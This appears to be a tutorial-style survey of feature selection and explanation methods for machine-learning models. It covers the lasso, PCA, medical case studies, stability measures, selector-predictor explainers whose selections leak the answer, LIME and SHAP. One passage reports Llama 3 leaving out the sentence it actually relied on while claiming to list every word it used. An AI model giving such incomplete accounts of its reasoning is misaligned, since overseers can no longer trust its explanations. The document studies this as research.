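The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. It minimises

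(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first part is the squared prediction error over n records. The second part is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by λ. Input features whose fitted coefficients are exactly zero drop out of the model.

It is easiest to see why some coefficients reach zero when the input features are uncorrelated and have the same scale. If ordinary regression would give a feature the coefficient z, the lasso gives it

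b = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0)

With λ at 0.2, a coefficient of 0.3 shrinks to 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0. A penalty on squared coefficients would instead divide every coefficient by the same number, so none would reach zero. A larger λ generally shortens the lasso's list of features. The analyst usually sets λ by comparing errors on held-out records.

In the running example, a lasso with λ = 0.05 gives B a coefficient of 0.3 and gives A and C coefficients that add up to 0.3. Coefficients for A and C of 0.3 and 0, 0 and 0.3, or 0.15 and 0.15 lead to the same predictions and the same penalty, so whether the published list includes A, C or both depends on a detail of the software.

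Decision tree learners also select features while building the tree. They often use information gain, but they recalculate it after every split. Once a tree has split on A, splitting on B gains a further 0.5 bits and splitting on C gains nothing. The tree therefore never tests C, although a filter based on the same score would rank B and C equally.

### Why Rosenfeld and Richardson prefer filters

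Rosenfeld and Richardson prefer filters because filters don't depend on any specific model. A filter can therefore reduce the number of inputs to a black box as easily as to a decision tree. The user can concentrate on a few features and their relation to the target, and a filter that selects subsets, such as CFS, may also show how the features relate to each other.

The same independence limits what a filter can explain. In the running example, medication (C) has an information gain of 0.311 bits, but the model never uses it, so presenting the filter's scores as an explanation of the model would be misleading. If the analyst filters first and trains the model on the chosen features alone, the list is guaranteed to include every feature the model uses. There is no such guarantee if the model was trained on every field before the filter was run.

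Rosenfeld and Richardson also suggest that the true causal relationship becomes clearer with fewer features, which seems too hopeful. If a filter keeps B and C, the list is as short as one with A and B, but a reader would probably mistake medication for a cause of the risk. Their preference is sound for readers who want to learn about the data. For a faithful account of a model, a wrapper or an embedded method is safer, since the model's own errors or coefficients determine which features stay.

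### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) creates new features, called components, instead of selecting from the existing ones. Each component is a weighted sum of the original features. With the overall size of the weights fixed, the first component has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest possible variance while being uncorrelated with those before it.

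In the running example, the first component is (A + C)/√2, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance, and the second is B, which accounts for the rest. The third, (A − C)/√2, is always zero, so two components replace three input features without any loss. A reader can also see from the components that blood pressure and medication move together, which makes one of them redundant.

The reader can no longer see whether the model depends on blood pressure or on the medication. A smoker with untreated high blood pressure has a value of 0.71 on the first component, halfway between the only two values in the records. A rule on that component treats this patient the same as one with normal blood pressure who takes the medication. PCA also ignores the target, so an analyst who kept only the component with the most variance would lose smoking and return to 75% accuracy.

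Rosenfeld and Richardson cite *Making machine learning models interpretable* as recommending PCA, and add that the derived features should be few and small. In that paper, Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa support PCA only with a reservation. They call it readily interpretable because its components are linear combinations of observed features, but they explain that medical experts often can't accept derived features unless these convert easily back into the original ones. This is because clinical guidelines tend to rely on simple scores for things that doctors measure. Derived features can also require more data collection, since someone has to collect all forty fields to compute a component that combines forty.

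### A brain tumour classifier with three inputs

The original paper on the neural network whose inputs fell from nearly 200 to 3 does not describe a filter, and the network it describes is not much of a black box. Rosenfeld and Richardson nevertheless present it as an example of how a filter can make a black box more explicit.

In *Robust discrimination of glioblastomas from metastatic brain tumors*, Vellido, Romero and colleagues wanted to distinguish two kinds of malignant tumour that look alike on a scan but need different treatment. They used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which records signal strength at many frequencies and so gives clues to the chemicals in the tissue. They sampled 195 values and joined two recordings made with different timings. If each recording supplied 195 values, the network started with 390 inputs. They trained it on data from 109 patients and tested it on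 another 40 from different centres.

The network has no hidden layer and closely resembles logistic regression. Its version with three inputs is a formula that anyone can work out by hand:

a = 3.473 − 0.548·L2.32 + 0.484·L2.29 − 0.493·S2.32

L and S stand for the long and short timing, and the numbers after them are positions in the spectrum. A positive result means a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body, and a negative one means a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain. Vellido and colleagues selected the inputs by backward elimination, based on the size of the network's weights. Unlike a filter, this method depends on the model.

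Four selections, with three, five, six and six inputs, each classified 34 of the 40 test patients correctly, but they made different kinds of mistakes. The five-input version found 9 of the 10 metastases and the three-input version found 7, but the five-input version made two more errors on glioblastomas. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that a random metastasis gets a higher score than a random glioblastoma, was 0.78 with three inputs and 0.86 with five. Vellido and colleagues chose the five-input version for their clinical software and used the three-input one mainly because it can be drawn in three dimensions.

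The 85% accuracy needs some caution, because 30 of the 40 test patients had glioblastomas and a program that always gave that answer would reach 75%. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best test-set results from repeating the selection with different starting points. Still, the result is a better explanation than its reputation suggests. Readers get the complete formula as well as the list, and specialists can connect most of the chosen frequencies with known substances such as creatine and lipids.

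### A questionnaire for Barrett's oesophagus

*Development and validation of a risk prediction model to diagnose Barrett's oesophagus* (2020), with Rosenfeld as first author, uses filters in a medical application. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. To find it, a doctor has to pass a camera down the throat, and most people who have this test turn out not to have the condition. The paper introduces MARK-BE, a model that estimates from a short questionnaire who should have the test.

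The study began with 40 input features from 1,299 patients, of whom 880 had the condition. Information gain was above zero for 24 of the features. CFS then reduced the 24 to 8 that each had independent diagnostic value. Four describe the patient (age, sex, waist size and smoking). The other four are how often the stomach hurts, how long the patient has had heartburn, how long they have had an acid taste, and whether they take medicine to suppress acid. The remaining 16 of the 24 had some association with the condition but added little to these eight.

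Of the learners the researchers tried, logistic regression predicted best, with an AUC of 0.87. Its AUC was 0.86 for the 523 patients held back from training and 0.81 for 398 patients from a separate study. The drop is modest, and these tests are better evidence than there was for the tumour classifier. But about two-thirds of the original patients had Barrett's oesophagus, a far higher proportion than a family doctor would see, and the researchers asked for further calibration and a prospective study in primary care.

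MARK-BE combines two sources of explanation. The filters shorten the list of features, and the regression coefficients show how each remaining feature counts in the prediction. The list alone could mislead a patient who saw acid-suppressing medicines on it into stopping them. The study suggests that overweight men who have long taken stomach medicines may deserve particular attention, so the medicines count towards the diagnosis, presumably because they indicate long-standing symptoms.

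A short list of features doesn't ensure that doctors will use a model. *A Practical Guide to Incorporating Novel Barrett’s Screening/Surveillance Tools into Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, reports that MARK-BE and similar tools have AUCs from 0.66 to 0.87 and that gastroenterology societies do not recommend them, although one American guideline allows doctors to consider them. One obstacle is that someone has to enter the information by hand. According to the review, tools whose inputs are already in the electronic record are more promising in the near term. Neither information gain nor CFS accounts for how hard a feature is to collect.

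### What a list of features leaves open

A correct list of features can still reveal very little about how the model works. If the example model uses only A and B, it could follow any of ten rules, because ten of the sixteen possible rules for turning two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer depend on both inputs. The model might flag patients with both conditions, with either, with exactly one, or with high blood pressure only if they don't smoke. The list shows that the model doesn't use medication, but not which of the ten rules it follows.

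Rosenfeld argues that a small set of features helps a user understand how input relates to output, even if the user doesn't understand the whole model, and that designers can therefore use more accurate models without losing much fidelity. The first claim is reasonable, but the second depends on the model. If a network has three yes-or-no inputs, a person can run it on all eight combinations and write down the answers, even if the network is huge. But if the inputs are three continuous measurements, the output could depend on them in a very complicated way, and knowing the names of the inputs would not help anyone predict the network's answer for a new patient.

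A list of features for the whole dataset is also the same for every patient. The example model's list has to include A, even though B = 0 alone determines the output for every non-smoker.

### Lists that change with the sample

Readers can treat a list of selected features as a finding about which features matter only if a similar sample would have led to a similar list. The usual check is to draw many bootstrap samples, each made by picking records at random with replacement, and run the selection on each.

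Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 measures of how well such lists agree. They warn that with so many available, researchers may drift towards the one that makes their own method look most stable. They set out five properties that a measure should have:

- It works even when the runs select different numbers of features.
- It falls as the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
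- Its upper and lower bounds do not depend on the number of features.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the lists are identical.
- It has a constant expected value when the selection is random.

None of the 15 had all five, so they proposed a new one:

Φ = 1 − [(1/d) Σⱼ sⱼ²] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

Here d is the number of input features, and k̄ is the average number selected per run. If feature j appears in a share pⱼ of the M runs, its variance is sⱼ² = M/(M − 1) · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The variance is zero if every run selects the feature or none does. The denominator is the variance we would expect if each run picked its features at random, so Φ is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones. *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, by Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, gives a few lines of code for the calculation. The only input is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each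 run.

Suppose 100 runs on the example give "A and B" 50 times and "B and C" 50 times. The variances of A and C are 0.2525 each and that of B is 0, for an average of 0.168. The denominator is ⅔ × ⅓ = 0.222, so Φ is 1 − 0.168/0.222 = 0.24. Φ is low even though two runs share 1.5 of their two features on average, because random pairs drawn from three features would share 1.33.

All 100 lists allow perfect prediction, so an analyst who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem. High stability doesn't prove that the choice of features is meaningful, either. A program that always breaks ties in favour of the leftmost column could reach a Φ of 1 here, but its list would change if someone reordered the columns.

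Evidence that selected features are stable also depends on what varies between runs. Vellido and colleagues call their selected frequencies stable because the same few kept coming up, but they repeated the selection on the same patients, starting from different initial settings of the network. These repeats give little evidence about which frequencies would be selected for another group of patients.

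Genetics provides a striking example, because a study may measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients at most. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of Samples Are Needed to Generate a Robust Gene List for Predicting Outcome in Cancer*, estimated that it would take several thousand patients for two independent studies of breast cancer to agree on half of their selected genes. Many genes have similar, weak correlations with survival, so small differences between samples can change their ranking. Two published lists could therefore have almost no genes in common and still predict about equally well, but a biologist who reads either one as a list of the genes that drive the disease will probably be misled.

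### Features that help without any link to the target

Filters that score one feature at a time miss features that matter only in combination. If the example model flagged patients with exactly one of A and B, each feature alone would have an information gain of zero, although together they would determine the model's output.

A suppressor variable is harder to detect. It has no association with the target, but it improves prediction by removing noise from another input feature. For example, a blood test's true signal might be +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The device adds a drift of +1 or −1 that varies from day to day and is unrelated to illness. A technician measures the drift by testing a reference sample. If all four combinations of signal and drift are equally common, the reading is 2, 0, 0 or −2. A reading of 0 can come from an ill or a healthy patient, so the best possible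 accuracy from the reading alone is 75%. Subtracting the drift from the reading classifies every patient correctly.

A univariate filter discards the drift because its information gain is zero. CFS also discards it, because adding the drift to the reading lowers the merit from 0.71 to 0.38. The merit falls partly because the two inputs correlate with each other, but that correlation is what makes the drift useful. A wrapper that tries the pair would keep the drift, as would a lasso with a small enough λ.

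The model then has a weight of +1 on the reading and −1 on the drift. A reader could easily mistake drift for a sign of good health, because the weights accurately describe the model but not the illness. Haufe and colleagues (2014) analysed this problem in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. Neuroimaging researchers often treated a large weight on a sensor as evidence that the brain activity of interest was nearby, when the sensor might only be helping to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, so that the result describes the data rather than the model. In the blood test, this changes (1, −1) to (1, 0), which correctly removes the drift.

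The tumour formula may contain a similar pair. L2.32 and L2.29 have nearly equal coefficients with opposite signs, and they are close together in the spectrum, where signals at nearby frequencies tend to rise and fall together. The network probably responds more to the difference between them than to the level of either. Vellido and colleagues treat the size of each coefficient as how strongly that frequency influences the prediction. This is a fair description of the formula, but the positive coefficient of L2.29 doesn't show that metastases have a stronger signal there.

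## Explaining by selecting features for a single prediction

Instance-wise feature selection makes a separate list of features for each record instead of one for the whole dataset. In the running example, it could show only B = 0 for a non-smoker, and both A and B for a patient the model flags.

Searching for the best subset of features for every record is slow, so the methods in this section train a neural network, the selector, to choose them. A second network, the predictor, predicts the answer using only those features. Because the predictor can't use values it never receives, the explanation seems faithful by construction.

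### Training a selector and a predictor together

For a record x with the answer y, the selector produces a mask s, which has a 1 for each input feature to show and a 0 for each one to hide. The masked record m(x, s) keeps the values of the shown features and has a placeholder, often zero, for the others. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the joint objective as

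maximise E[log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)]

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct answer, and R grows with the number of features shown. E is the average over all the records and the selector's random choices of mask. A larger λ gives shorter explanations but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, applied this idea to text. Their generator selects pieces of a review as a rationale, and an encoder predicts the sentiment from the rationale alone. Nobody has to mark the right passages for training. According to Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, the penalty favours short rationales and consecutive words, so the result should read as a phrase rather than scattered words. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*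 (2023) still describes a generator and a predictor as the typical design.

L2X and INVASE, both from 2018, extended the approach to tables and images. L2X selects at most k features for each record, where the user sets k in advance. INVASE makes a separate random choice about whether to select each feature, with a penalty for each one selected, so the number can vary between records.

Training is difficult because a feature is either shown or hidden, and ordinary gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly. L2X replaces this either-or choice with a smooth approximation during training. INVASE uses a trial-and-error method from reinforcement learning, which is much slower. In one later comparison on small synthetic datasets, L2X took 3 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes.

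### How a selection can carry the answer

The selector receives the whole record, so its choice of features can reveal the output to the predictor, which receives only part of the record. Suppose that in the running example the selector chooses A whenever the output is 1 and C whenever it is 0. The predictor can then be right for every patient using only which feature it received, regardless of that feature's value. A reader would conclude that high blood pressure alone explains why some patients were flagged, and that medication explains why the others were not.

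The joint objective rewards this behaviour, so better training makes the problem worse. A code that shows even fewer features reveals A for flagged patients and nothing for the others, which averages 0.25 features per patient, while the smallest sets that really are sufficient average 1.25. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution to the joint objective never shows more than one feature if the inputs fully determine the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers.

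In an extreme case on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, L2X gave the predictor a single pixel of each image, and the predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an equivalent for text, in which the selector gives the predictor a full stop for a positive prediction and a comma for a negative one.

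A selection can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector could use the troponin value to choose between the two images and then show only the chosen image. The choice can give the predictor the information it needs about troponin, but the reader sees no sign that troponin mattered.

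### EVAL-X and REAL-X

EVAL-X tests for such codes. It trains a separate evaluator on records in which each feature is hidden or shown by a coin toss. These masks don't depend on the record, so the evaluator learns to rely on the feature values. With enough data and a good enough network, it learns the true probability of each answer given any subset of values. The tester then gives the evaluator the features the selector chose and checks how well it predicts the answer.

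In the running example, showing A = 1 for a flagged patient gives "flag" a probability of 0.5, because half the patients with high blood pressure get a flag. Showing C = 0 gives "no flag" a probability of 1, and showing C = 1 gives it 0.5. The average over the four kinds of patient is 0.75, although the original predictor scored 100%. Always showing A would also average 0.75, so switching between A and C doesn't raise the average once the evaluator ignores the code.

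REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. Its predictor learns from random masks and never adapts to the selector's choices, so the two networks cannot learn to signal the answer through which features are selected. The selector then learns to pick a small set of features from which this predictor gives the right answer. Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains both networks jointly, to check that the improvement didn't come from other details of the training.

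| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor on MNIST | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The L2X result is hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X because its predictor and the EVAL-X evaluator are trained in the same way, but gaps this large are hard to explain by that alone.

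Synthetic data provides a more independent check because the researchers know which features matter. In three datasets, the sign of the eleventh input feature determines which of two formulas produces the answer, so every correct explanation includes that feature. REAL-X selected it for every record, while the other methods selected it for 24% to 62% of records. However, REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X. Up to 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% of theirs.

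Jethani and colleagues then asked two radiologists to rank the four methods on 50 chest X-rays, by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. Under EVAL-X, the three joint methods had accuracies from 51.7% to 54.0% on these images, close to chance. The ranking is good evidence that REAL-X chose medically sensible regions, but it doesn't show that a particular classifier relied on them, since a classifier can reach its answer from regions that no radiologist would use.

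### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem as a statistical dependence. Let v be the set of features that the selector chose for a record, and a their values. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(y | values of v are a, selector chose v) ≠ P(y | values of v are a)

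The selector's choice then provides information about the answer beyond the values themselves. In the running example, the probability of a flag given A = 1 is 0.5, but it rises to 1 if we also know that the selector chose A.

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. But people often limit explanations to one or two features, which may make that score unattainable. Suppose a, b and c are fair coin tosses, and the answer matches a 90% of the time if c = 1 and matches b 90% of the time if c = 0. A selector limited to one feature can show whichever of a and b is relevant. This encodes, because the choice of feature reveals c. Yet EVAL-X gives the misleading explanation a higher score, an average log-probability of about −0.44, than an explanation that always shows c, which scores −0.69.

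REAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, where a colour determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it always selected the relevant animal and never the colour. The separately trained predictor hadn't learned a code, but the selector still used the colour to choose the animal, and the explanation didn't show the colour to the reader.

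Their proposed test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I

I is the average amount of information that the choice of features gives about the answer once the values are known. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. A large enough α correctly ranks any explanation that encodes against any that doesn't. The required α depends on the pair, so a fixed value, such as the 20 used in the experiments, could miss slight encoding. Both terms also depend on trained networks, whose errors can distort the score.

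STRIPE-X detected encoding in explanations by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Each film review contained two adjectives and a last sentence that determined which one described the film, sometimes with an instruction to swap them. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 named the adjective that described the film but left out the last sentence, even though the prompt had told it to include all the words it had used.

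### Selection without leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard, under which the choice of features must give no extra information about the answer (label leakage) or the hidden values (feature leakage). They prove that a selector meets this standard exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. If two records agree on those values, the selector must be equally likely to make that selection for both.

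Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), enforces the rule by the order in which it works:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not, choose one or more further features on the same basis and reveal them permanently.
4. Repeat until the method stops or reaches its limit, then predict from the revealed values.

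The selector receives only the values already revealed, so hidden values can't influence the selection. However, it has no values when it makes the first choice, so that choice can't adapt to the record. In the running example, SUWR could always reveal smoking first, then reveal blood pressure only if the patient smokes.

| A, B, C | Answer | Selection that encodes the answer | A smallest sufficient selection | Smoking first |
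|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | No flag | C = 0 | B = 0 | B = 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | No flag | C = 0 | A = 0 | B = 1, A = 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | No flag | C = 1 | B = 0 | B = 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | Flag | A = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 |
| Average number shown | | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The smallest sufficient selections can still leak information. The selector shows A alone only for the second patient, so anyone who knows the pattern can tell that this patient smokes. This is feature leakage, but it isn't encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, because A = 0 already guarantees the answer. "Normal blood pressure" is a good explanation for a reader who wants to know why this patient wasn't flagged, but the stricter standard rules it out.

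In their main experiment, Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten yes-or-no features in five pairs, with an answer that depended on the product of each pair. They calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features, which is impossible unless the choice of features encodes information about the answer. But a selector could also exceed the limit harmlessly by showing only one feature of a pair when that feature is zero, since the product is then zero whatever the other feature is. The result therefore doesn't establish that every selection by REAL-X was misleading.

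SUWR stayed within the limit. On synthetic data where one feature determines which formula applies, it selected that feature for every record. It also shows its selections in order. For example, it recognised a pair of trousers in a clothing image from two small patches, and a reader can see how the prediction changed after each patch. But SUWR runs its selector again at every step, which could take a lot of computation for inputs with many features. Oosterhuis and colleagues leave scaling it up to future work.

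### Random values in place of hidden ones

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training but try to make the code unreadable. Their predictor receives a blend of each feature's real value and a random draw from that feature's values in the data:

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

The selector sets mⱼ between 0 and 1, and a feature counts as selected if mⱼ is above 0.5. The blend changes smoothly, so ordinary gradient training works. The predictor no longer receives a recognisable placeholder that could act as a signal.

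On synthetic data, Hide&Seek identified the switching feature for 100% of records in the median run, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. Their theory predicts a rate near 50% from leakage. If the selector hides the switch whenever it is positive, the predictor can learn to treat a hidden switch as positive, so the selector can leave the feature out for half the records without reducing accuracy. Hide&Seek ran in 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

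The theoretical guarantee against leakage is weaker than these results. It requires each feature to be fully shown or fully hidden, and replacements to fit the values still shown. In practice, Ellinson and colleagues blend the values and draw each replacement independently. In the running example, C always equals A in the records, but an independent draw for C would often differ from A, so a predictor could learn to recognise a replacement.

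The derivation also treats the selected set as fixed, although the selector chooses it based on the record. For example, if a selector shows a coin when it lands heads and tosses it again when it lands tails, the predictor sees heads 75% of the time instead of 50%. This violates the guarantee's requirement that the blended data match the original data.

The method is also less accurate on realistic inputs. On strongly correlated credit-card data with artificial labels, 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant in the three tasks with a switch. Ellinson and colleagues say that REAL-X avoids leakage, which contradicts both 2024 papers. They compared eight methods but did not include SUWR. It is unclear whether joint training with random replacements can match SUWR's guarantee with less computation.

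### Whether the selection explains the data or a model

A selector without leakage can still give an unfaithful explanation of an existing model. Senetaire and colleagues distinguish two ways to train a selector and predictor. Training them on the true answers creates a new model with its own explanations. Training them on the answers of a finished black box makes the method a post-hoc tool, and the new predictor may reach those answers in a different way than the black box does.

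If someone trains SUWR on the example model's answers, it could reveal smoking first and then, for smokers, medication instead of blood pressure. Since the values for blood pressure and medication are equal in every record, this selection predicts every answer correctly, gets the best possible scores on EVAL-X and STRIPE-X, and leaks nothing, but it includes a feature that the model doesn't use. Only patients outside the records, such as a smoker with untreated high blood pressure, could expose the mistake, and none of these methods tests the model on such patients.

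## How a separate tool builds an explanation

Most post-hoc tools are simpler than a trained selector. They feed inputs to the finished model, compare the outputs and turn the results into something a person can read.

The main advantage of a separate tool is that it can explain a model without changing it. A hospital with an accurate neural network doesn't have to replace it with a small decision tree to get explanations. Many tools need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any kind of model, including one whose owner keeps its structure secret but lets others query it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an analyst can therefore also compare very different models using the same kind of explanation.

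The other advantage of a separate tool is that its explanation can use a different representation from the model's. A text classifier may represent each word as a long row of numbers, but a tool can present its explanation as a few words from the text. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that the learner or the features limit the explanations available from the other two sources, while the designer of a separate tool can fit the explanation to a particular reader.

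| Design | Input | Procedure | Output | Feature analysis inside the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Many records and the model's answers to them | Train a small tree or rule list on those answers | A readable model | Yes, the learner chooses which features to test |
| LIME | One record and access to the model | Alter the record many times and fit a linear model to the answers | A few weights | Yes, it selects features and weights them |
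| SHAP | One record, background data and access to the model | Reveal the features in different orders and average the changes in output | A score for each feature | Yes, it scores every feature |
| Gradient methods | One input and the network's internal workings | Calculate how the output responds to each input feature | Scores, often drawn as a saliency map | Yes, they score every feature or pixel |
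| Counterfactual | One record and access to the model | Search for the closest input with a different answer | An altered record | In part, it finds features whose change is enough |
| Prototypes | One record or a whole dataset | Find similar or typical records | Real examples | No, it selects records |

### Surrogate trees and output agreement

A surrogate's learner solves the ordinary problem of supervised learning, with the black box's answers in place of the known ones. If b is the black box and w ranges over readable models, such as trees of depth three, the learner looks for

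w* = arg min (1/n) Σ S(w(xᵢ), b(xᵢ))

where S is again the error of a single prediction. Rosenfeld and Richardson cite many versions of this idea, including trees that imitate neural networks and rule lists that imitate large collections of trees. In one case, the tree was less accurate than the neural network used to train it, but people could read it.

In the running example, a surrogate might first test C (medication) and then B (smoking):

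- C = 0: no flag
- C = 1 and B = 0: no flag
- C = 1 and B = 1: flag

This tree agrees with the model on every record, so its output agreement is 100%. A learner could produce it because A (high blood pressure) and C (medication) have the same value in every record. The tree and the model disagree on cases outside the records. Only the model flags a smoker with untreated high blood pressure (1, 1, 0), and only the tree flags a smoker with normal blood pressure who takes the medication (0, 1, 1). Anyone who read the tree as an account of the model would believe that the model uses medication and ignores blood pressure.

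Output agreement therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it. On all eight combinations of A, B and C, the tree agrees with the model only 75% of the time, the same as a program that never flags anyone. Training the surrogate on all eight would solve the problem here, because C would then be unrelated to the model's answer. This is harder with realistic data, because the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no feature and a black box may behave erratically on patients unlike any it was trained on.

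Even on real records, a surrogate's predictions rarely match the model's perfectly. If they match for 95% of patients, then for the other 5% the surrogate explains an answer that the model didn't give.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as

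ξ(x) = arg min over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, g is a simple model that could explain it, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For linear explanations, it is a weighted squared error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered version of x, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each part of x that is present in z and a zero for each part that is absent. The parts are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in an image, where the tool greys out the absent patches. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) decreases as the distance D between x and z increases, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

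The procedure has four steps:

1. Switch off parts of x at random to make several thousand altered inputs.
2. Run the model on each one and record the output.
3. Use a lasso to select K parts, where K is the length of explanation the reader can handle.
4. Fit a weighted linear model to those K parts and show the reader its coefficients.

The third step applies feature selection, which an analyst might use on a whole dataset, to the model's outputs for inputs close to one record.

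For patient 111, suppose the tool tries all eight combinations and halves a combination's weight for each feature that differs from the patient. The best linear fit, including a constant, is

g = −4/9 + ⅔A + ⅔B

Medication correctly gets no weight, but the other weights depend on the neighbourhood. If all eight combinations count equally, A and B each get ½, and as the neighbourhood shrinks, their weights approach 1. The fit is also only approximate, even for patient 111 itself, where g is 8/9 and the model's output is 1.

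A straight line cannot represent the rule "A and B". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit's error on the altered inputs and showing it to the user. This is sensible, but a small error doesn't guarantee that the altered inputs were realistic. In the example, half of the combinations describe patients who never occur in the records.

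"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right for 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" came from the message headers. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, because the test messages had the same headers. With LIME's explanation, a reader can see that the classifier would fail on messages from elsewhere, without knowing the mathematics behind it.

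LIME explains a single prediction, but a variant called SP-LIME selects a diverse set of predictions and presents their explanations together. This gives a user some idea of how the whole model behaves without a global surrogate.

### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The input features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this record and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give each feature i its Shapley value:

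φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include i, and M is the total number of features. The function v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature i becomes known, over all orders of revealing the features.

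The model cannot run with features missing, so the tool has to fill them in. It can draw their values without regard to the known features, which this section calls independent sampling. With conditional sampling, it draws them only from patients who match the known values. For patient 111, the two methods give these averages:

| Known values | Average output, independent sampling | Average output, conditional sampling |
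|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C = 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, C = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B = 1, C = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

With independent sampling, revealing A raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, and then revealing B raises it to 1. In this order, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.5. If B comes before A, these amounts are swapped. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.375. C never changes the average, so it gets 0.

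With conditional sampling, C = 1 implies A = 1, so whichever of A and C comes first receives all the credit for blood pressure. Over all six orders, B gets 5/12, and A and C get 1/6 each. Medication now has a positive score even though the model never uses it. Both sets of scores add up to 0.75, which is the patient's output of 1 minus the average of 0.25.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature gets no credit (missingness), and a feature's score never falls if a change to the model leaves the feature's contribution to every combination of other features the same or larger (consistency). But the proof applies only after someone has chosen v, so it isn't a reason to prefer one column of the table to the other.

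The same paper shows that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights change. A combination in which k of the M features are present gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [(M choose k) · k · (M − k)]

and the fitted line has to match v exactly when no features are known and when all are. This method is called Kernel SHAP. In the running example, all six incomplete combinations have equal weight, and with independent sampling the result is 0.25 + 0.375A + 0.375B. For patient 111, that is exactly 1, unlike LIME's 8/9.

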